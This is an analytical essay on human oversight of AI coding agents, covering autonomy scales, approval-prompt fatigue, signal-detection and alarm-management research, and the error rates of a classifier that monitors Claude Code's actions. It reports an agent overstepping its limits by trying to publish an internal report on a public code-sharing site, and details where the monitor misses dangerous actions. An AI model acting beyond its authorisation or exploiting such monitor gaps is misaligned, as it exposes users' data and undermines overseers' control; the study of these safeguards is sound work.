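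The experiments are the weaker part of the defence. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue on the framework, which opened with a critical paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they largely shared his doubts about the evidence. They wrote that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. All three wanted researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems designers of real systems face.

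The levels seem safe to use for stating who may do what. For example, "the agent deletes nothing without approval" is a rule that an engineer can build and an auditor can check. But someone has to observe a particular team to learn whether it will make more mistakes after a move from level 5 to level 7.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Several authors have since published scales for AI agents. The one closest to this tradition is by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who define five levels by the role left to the user:

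- As an operator, the user makes the decisions and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over a part.
- As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions about facts and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something risky.
- As an observer, the user watches and can switch the agent off.

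An approver in this scheme may see one request in an hour of work, because the agent asks only about actions that it judges risky or that a rule written beforehand classes as risky. Everything else goes ahead without approval. A user who must allow every command manages by consent at each step, but this approver manages most actions by exception or less.

This scale describes the person's new role, which answers part of Dekker and Woods's complaint. It also treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the model's capability. The same model can wait for instructions in one product and run overnight in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) go further and rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. A narrow agent that runs unattended therefore gets a different profile from a general one with the same autonomy.

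### What developers do

The scales describe what an agent may do, but little of what its supervisor does day to day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers identified four forms of oversight from the interviews.

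"A priori control" happens before the agent gets a task. Some developers wrote lists of things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions about the project. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did, and one used an agent that another team had set up.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer breaks the work into pieces small enough to test. One developer did this after learning that an agent left alone would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. The developer had to provide the consistency that Fitts's group could take for granted in a machine.

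Developers rarely practised the third form, real-time monitoring. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and checked it only when something seemed odd, such as a run that went on too long. Intervening didn't work well. One developer found that an agent failed to get back on track after being corrected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

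Developers discussed post hoc review, the checking of finished work, more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, but many took shortcuts. They skimmed, assumed the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

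These forms fit Sheridan's list fairly well. Co-planning is planning, a priori control is teaching, and a developer who updates the instruction file after a failure is learning. Post hoc review fits less well, because Sheridan's supervisor watched the arm and saw the nut come off, whereas these developers inspected finished work that they had mostly not watched the agent produce. Post hoc review was also new work of the kind Dekker and Woods described. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first, because the agent had written it. Another had to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else.

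The study's limits affect the third form most. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch. Agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day, and a supervisor who waits until the end of such a task may have far more to review and undo.

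### What the usage data show

Such habits vary with experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions. At the time, the company's widely used coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had completed 750.

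Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic attributes the increase to users moving from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary, which is a move from consent to exception.

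That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that individual users changed. The auto-approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may have been changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

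A higher interruption rate doesn't prove that users are watching closely, either. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, which a user can notice without following the work. Developers described similar rough cues to Dhanorkar and colleagues. If the 32% share held for experienced users, they would add context or correct the agent in about three of every hundred turns.

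The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves a person little time to watch. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Among agents that customers had built on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People check individual actions less on complex work because approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows.

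Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the product that such a rule would slow down. Still, its data suggest that mandatory approval prompts would conflict with how many frequent users choose to work.

### One coding agent, stage by stage

Claude Code has changed since those data were collected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the three original options: approving commands and edits one at a time, confining the agent to a sandbox (a sealed-off area where it can do little damage), or turning off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August. In this mode, a separate program, the classifier,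 checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to find out why a login page rejects valid passwords, and to fix it. The four stages then look like this:

| Stage | With approval prompts | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent searches and reads files by itself | The same, with an automatic scan for malicious instructions in what it reads |
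| Analysing it | The agent works out the cause, and the user can read its explanation | The same |
| Choosing | The agent picks a fix; the user can ask to approve a plan first (level 5) | The same option; without it, the agent chooses alone (level 7) |
| Acting | The agent asks before each edit or command (level 5) | The agent acts and shows what it did, unless the classifier blocks it (level 7) |

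With either setting, the first two stages are almost fully automatic. If the agent never opens the file that contains the fault, it may still produce a sensible-looking diagnosis, a tidy plan and a harmless command. The user can approve all three without noticing the omission, and an approval prompt at the last stage wouldn't reveal it. One developer in the interviews guarded against this by spot-checking whether the agent had left important files out of its analysis.

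Users also behave very differently at the third and fourth stages, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people have more to contribute when deciding what to do. A plan is about the user's own goal, and reviewing it lets the user correct the agent before it starts working toward the wrong one. However, the two rates don't measure how many errors people catch, since most commands are routine and a user may reject a sound plan out of preference.

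Auto mode is hard to place on the ten levels because the scale has only two parties, a person and a computer. In auto mode, a second computer can block the agent's actions, and the agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This is a form of adaptive automation triggered by the agent's behavior rather than the operator's workload.

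Even the old default did not reliably show how people used the agent. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with the permission checks bypassed, which put them at level 7 without a classifier. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. The same user may therefore let the agent repair the login page at level 7, then hold it to level 5 for installing the repair on the live site.

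## Detecting rare errors among correct actions

Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, so a user who keeps approval prompts on has to spot the rare one she should refuse. People were already bad at noticing rare signals in the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for blips on a screen. Psychologists have since worked out some of the reasons.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

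People sometimes miss a fault because they can't tell it from a harmless event, and sometimes because they can but want stronger evidence before calling anything a problem. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each cause, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

A supervisor can be modeled as scoring each action by how suspicious it looks. Dangerous actions score higher on average, but some harmless ones score higher than some dangerous ones. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and harmless actions, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion is the score above which she flags an action. Lowering it raises both her hit rate (the share of dangerous actions she flags) and her false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions she flags). To catch more dangerous actions without raising more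 false alarms, she needs greater sensitivity.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common danger is and what each mistake costs. For any score, let β be how many times more likely a dangerous action is to produce it than a harmless one. Flagging an action is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. If a share p of all actions is dangerous, this happens when β exceeds

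β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The formula leaves out rewards for correct answers. If half of all actions are dangerous and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 1, and the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like a dangerous action than a harmless one. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, β* rises to 999.

The table shows what the best possible criterion achieves with those 10,000 actions. It assumes a d′ of 2, which would let her sort an even mix of dangerous and harmless actions with 84% accuracy.

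| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | β* | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 157 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8.4 | 1,586 |

If a supervisor minds an unnecessary refusal about as much as a miss, approving practically everything is close to the best she can do, so it may not be a sign of laziness or an inability to spot errors. Her employer may think a miss is a thousand times worse than an unnecessary refusal. But unless her sensitivity improves, the employer would have to accept well over a thousand needless refusals to get that level of caution.

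### The vigilance decrement

During World War II, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council report, they missed more blips the longer a watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

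In a test Mackworth published in 1948, a person watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and responded whenever it made a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one step a second, that is roughly one step in 150. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments also found this decline, which was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

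People on watch also raise fewer false alarms as time passes. In many experiments, therefore, their sensitivity hadn't changed but their criterion had risen, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as when events come quickly, signals are hard to make out, or the watcher must compare each event with a remembered standard. Reviewing an agent's commands is probably one of these tasks, because the user must remember what the task requires and judge each command against it.

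### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

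After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this automation-induced complacency. When monitoring was people's only task, the complacency disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency therefore looks more like a decision, perhaps an unconscious one, to direct attention elsewhere than like a general drop in alertness.

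People using AI agents nearly always have something else they could turn their attention to. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

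The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they found it. More experienced programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

A visible failure seemed to restore people's attention only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught it once out of 11 times. This fits the finding that people check an erratic machine more carefully than a steady one, but the evidence is weak. Only six people did those 11 tasks, and catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before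 one.

### When faults are rare

Two-thirds of the tasks in that experiment contained a defect. Real faults are much less common, and rarity makes each one harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without a target.

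*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) showed that many of these misses happened because people had already pressed "absent" out of habit by the time they saw the target. Twenty people searched 1,400 pictures for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this option missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%.

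If the same is true of approval prompts, holding each approved command for a few seconds would let some users take back a hasty "yes". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explained misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. But a user who dismisses prompts in a second or two is closer to the people in their experiment, who averaged less than three seconds per picture.

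Slips can't be the whole explanation, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures that should have stopped hasty answers but did not solve the problem. These include forcing a delay before responding, filming the searchers, and using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers another explanation, that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare.

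The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players had to look for 78 different illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a user could become good at catching an agent's usual mistakes and still approve a kind she has never seen.

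### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that applied this kind of test to approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what, and they worked in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it did not run anything dangerous.

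The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well throughout a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 if both had reviewed every command.

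The fall from 17% to 5% fits the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

The test setting makes it hard to say how an ordinary developer would do. The testers weren't guarding their own code and had little reason to fear an accident. Under the formula for β*, a reviewer who would barely be harmed by a miss is justified in approving nearly everything. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity without that false-alarm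 rate. They may have failed to recognise the danger, or recognised it and seen no reason to care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment when it made auto mode the default.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

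Anthropic also infers that users often click by reflex, because they approve 97% of prompts for a single action. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because if 10 prompts in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it suggests that users are willing to refuse when they have a view.

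### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The user can't detect a danger hidden in the script, however carefully she reads the prompt. Attributing every careless-looking approval to "fatigue" therefore puts too much of the blame on her.

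Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, of whom 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were nearly three times those of the other developers, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported more approval without close review than others, for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports, and developers in safety-critical work may be more honest about their habits. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect that more warnings would help much.

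### What gets through

Suppose an agent asks to take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and that reviewers perform as they did in Anthropic's experiment:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier and testers together | 9.0 | 1.0 |

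At three seconds per prompt, a person would spend more than eight hours clicking to stop one or two dangerous actions. The classifier does far better, but if its misses are independent, it still has a 69% chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous actions. That is much too high for an action that could destroy a company's only copy of its data. These figures are for clearly dangerous commands, and both kinds of reviewer would presumably miss more of the subtle ones.

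### Inserted test cases

Airport security has long used Threat Image Projection to make threats seem less rare to screeners. The system adds a false image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, she learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners who fall below a set standard over a month must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases also help people find real targets. In one experiment, students searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Adding 50 test displays with feedback to 150 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in another experiment, where the target was the same letter in every test display, detection of the other letter did not improve. Becker and colleagues concluded that test cases work by directing people's attention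 towards things that resemble the test targets.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases detected no more cancers than having two people screen each image.

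For AI agents, the number of fake prompts needed is an obstacle. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, each target already appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. To raise the share of dangerous prompts from 10 in 10,000 to 10%, a company would have to add 1,100 fake dangerous prompts, and users already complain about the real prompts. The fakes would also have to resemble dangers that nobody has seen yet.

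Test cases seem more useful for measurement. A company can count the dangerous commands its staff refuse, but can't easily count the ones they approve. Adding a few fake dangerous commands a month would let it estimate the share that staff catch. If that share were 14%, the company could stop relying on approval prompts.

### Rotation

Mackworth found that a half-hour break after the first half-hour of watching restored performance. Organisations that need people to watch screens can therefore keep sessions short and rotate staff.

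Rotating reviewers can reduce the errors they miss because they have been watching too long, but not those they miss because errors are rare. Anthropic's figures suggest that rotation would achieve little with approval prompts. If every reviewer were as fresh as the testers were early in their sessions, they would stop 1.7 of the 10 dangerous actions instead of 1.4. A replacement would also have to learn what the agent was supposed to be doing, and someone who uses an agent alone has no one to take over.

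### Fewer and larger decisions

An alternative is to ask people for approval less often. If software approves the routine actions, a larger share of the remaining prompts will involve real problems, and signal detection theory predicts that people will refuse more of those prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so people did not block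 more of the overreaching actions even though the share of these among the prompts rose from 39% to 70%.

A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

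Yan's experiment isn't a fair test of approval fatigue, because 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone and problems were common from the start. Some of the excessive actions were also helpful. For example, under full manual approval, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. But the results show that removing prompts doesn't by itself make people judge the remaining ones better. The second group did benefit from spending less time on the task, at 120 seconds compared with 142.

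People may judge better if each prompt contains more evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while file edits and plans are presented in more detail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone. This would help users save their attention for the few actions where missing an error would do serious harm.

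Approving a whole plan instead of its separate steps goes further, replacing dozens of small decisions with one that the user is better placed to make. But it does not cover what the agent does when the plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user could have read the original plan carefully and found nothing to object to. The classifier stopped the attempt to publish because it was checking each action as it came.

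## Alarms and requests for help

A program that lets routine actions through and alerts a person only to suspicious ones works as an alarm. The person no longer has to find the rare problem among thousands of harmless events, but she has to decide how seriously to take each alert. Her decision depends largely on how often earlier alerts were worth answering.

### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

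An alarm system's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that point to a real problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that this share can be very low even for a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate, because collisions are rare.

Let p be the share of events that are real problems, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Real problems that set off the alarm then make up p × H of all events, and harmless events that set it off make up (1 − p) × F. Dividing the first by the total gives

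positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a car's radar assesses 100,000 close approaches to other vehicles, 10 of which would end in a collision. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the driver gets about 10 real warnings and 1,000 false ones, so only 1% of the warnings are real. A perfect hit rate would barely change this. For half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

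Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, wrote that designers often choose an alarm's threshold without considering how common the problem is. People then neglect the alarm, which the paper calls disuse. Each false alarm also makes later correct warnings less useful, because a driver who has heard a hundred false warnings may not brake for the next one. A designer who accepts many false alarms for one more correct warning, on the grounds that a crash is thousands of times worse than a needless beep, would overlook this effect. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods found in 1985 that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

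In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of people using imperfect diagnostic aids and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable left people worse off than having no aid. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, which suggests that busy people depend on an aid even when it is poor.

The 70% threshold is the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, not a target for positive predictive value. The collision warning above is right 99% of the time, although 99% of its warnings are false. Overall reliability is not very informative for rare events. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm that never goes off is 99.9% reliable.

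### Three Mile Island and the alarm flood

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve's opening mechanism had lost power, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

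Over a hundred alarms went off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator, Craig Faust, told investigators, because it was giving the crew no useful information. About ten minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, a clear sign of a leak, but the crew did not recognise it. They closed a backup valve only after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then more than a third of the cooling water had escaped and the core was badly damaged.

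Some warnings had lost their meaning before the accident began. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An emergency procedure listed a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, but a valve leaked slightly, so the crew were used to readings near 200°F. They dismissed that morning's readings, which reached 285°F.

Fewer alarms might not have saved the reactor, because the operators' training had taught them to worry about having too much water in the system, and a misleading level gauge led them to cut back the emergency supply. But the many alarms made it harder for them to notice evidence that they were wrong.

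Something similar happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in July 1994, after a lightning strike upset the plant. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that alarms came every two or three seconds for hours, while liquid built up unnoticed in a vessel that eventually overflowed and caused an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that the control system here also showed the wrong position for a valve, displaying it as open when it was shut.

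### A budget for alarms

The process industries responded by limiting how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known documents are EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their limits:

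| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm every ten minutes | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The Milford Haven operators were each getting alarms at about twelve times the rate that starts a flood.

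The limits reflect the work each alarm requires: an operator must notice it, investigate, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked, as the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* explains. One alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, leaves time for other duties, and about 300 a day is the most an operator can manage. Even Dunn and Sands, who chair the committee behind ISA-18.2, acknowledge in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that not everyone agrees with these rules of thumb.

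Dunn and Sands define an alarm more strictly than everyday usage does, as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a response. Anything an operator merely ought to know is an "alert" and belongs on a separate list. When plants review their alarms by this rule, they often remove half of them. Dunn and Sands also want priority to depend on how soon the operator must act and what the action would prevent, assuming that the automatic protections work. If a tank will shut off its own inflow before it overflows, the high-level alarm's priority should reflect the fact that responding to it prevents a shutdown. The target is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high.

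HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the operator must have enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse. An alarm that arrives too late for her to act only increases her workload.

### Ignored alarms in hospitals

Intensive care units far exceed these limits. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five units in San Francisco over 31 days, a total of 2.56 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but audible alarms alone averaged 187 per bed per day, so two beds produced more than the 300 a day that a plant operator can manage.

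Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A patient brushing their teeth could set off an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it.

Drew and colleagues also describe a widely publicised death in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In one study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

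Nurses are selective about which alarms they ignore, however. Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and his colleagues analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, or about one in 235, and that the median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the nurses responded to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, and the hospital says they responded to the alarms that required action in under a minute.

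The nurses evidently used other clues, such as the type of alarm and what they knew about the child, to choose which alarms to answer first. Most of the slow responses therefore did no harm. The dangerous alarm is one that resembles the harmless ones, as a low-heart-rate alarm may have in 2010. Someone supervising an AI agent has fewer clues if all its requests look alike.

### An agent's filter as an alarm

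In March 2026 Anthropic published the design and error rates of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. File reads, and file edits within the project folder, bypass the classifier because they change nothing or are easy to review and undo. Most other actions go to a fast first stage, in which a model answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same evidence again in a second stage and reasons through the case before deciding.

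The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. The first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and the full system 17%. Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are, so the table assumes one in 1,000 and applies these rates to 100,000 actions:

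| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged, of 99,900 | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1% | About 17% |

The second stage lets about ten more dangerous actions through and removes about 8,100 false alarms. This could be a bad trade if nobody had to read the flags. But if the first stage sent its flags straight to a person, she would have to refuse nearly 90% of the truly dangerous actions among them to do as well as the two stages do without her. The testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused under 14%, and at that rate she would stop 13 of the 100 dangerous actions. People might examine a flagged action more carefully than an ordinary prompt, but with about 91 false flags for every real one, they would soon have reason to stop taking that extra care.

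The alarm standards lead to the same conclusion. If an agent sends the classifier an action every ten seconds, the first stage alone would raise about 31 flags an hour, while both stages together would raise fewer than two. Dunn and Sands consider more than 30 alarms an hour very likely to be too demanding.

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 68% of the final flags would be real, but if one in 10,000 were, about 2% would be. So if developers make an agent safer without changing its filter, each flag is less likely to be real, and people may pay less attention to the few that matter.

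The miss rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases. The classifier missed nine of them (17%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions seem to be harder to catch, since the classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the later experiment.

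A blocked agent usually looks for a safer route by itself, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. The return to manual approval after repeated blocks works as a second alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks, so this second alarm should rarely go off by chance in a short session. An agent that works for days could reach twenty through false alarms alone, so a limit on the rate of blocks would suit it better than a limit on the total.

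### When an agent should ask

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user can settle what they meant when more reasoning about the command can't.

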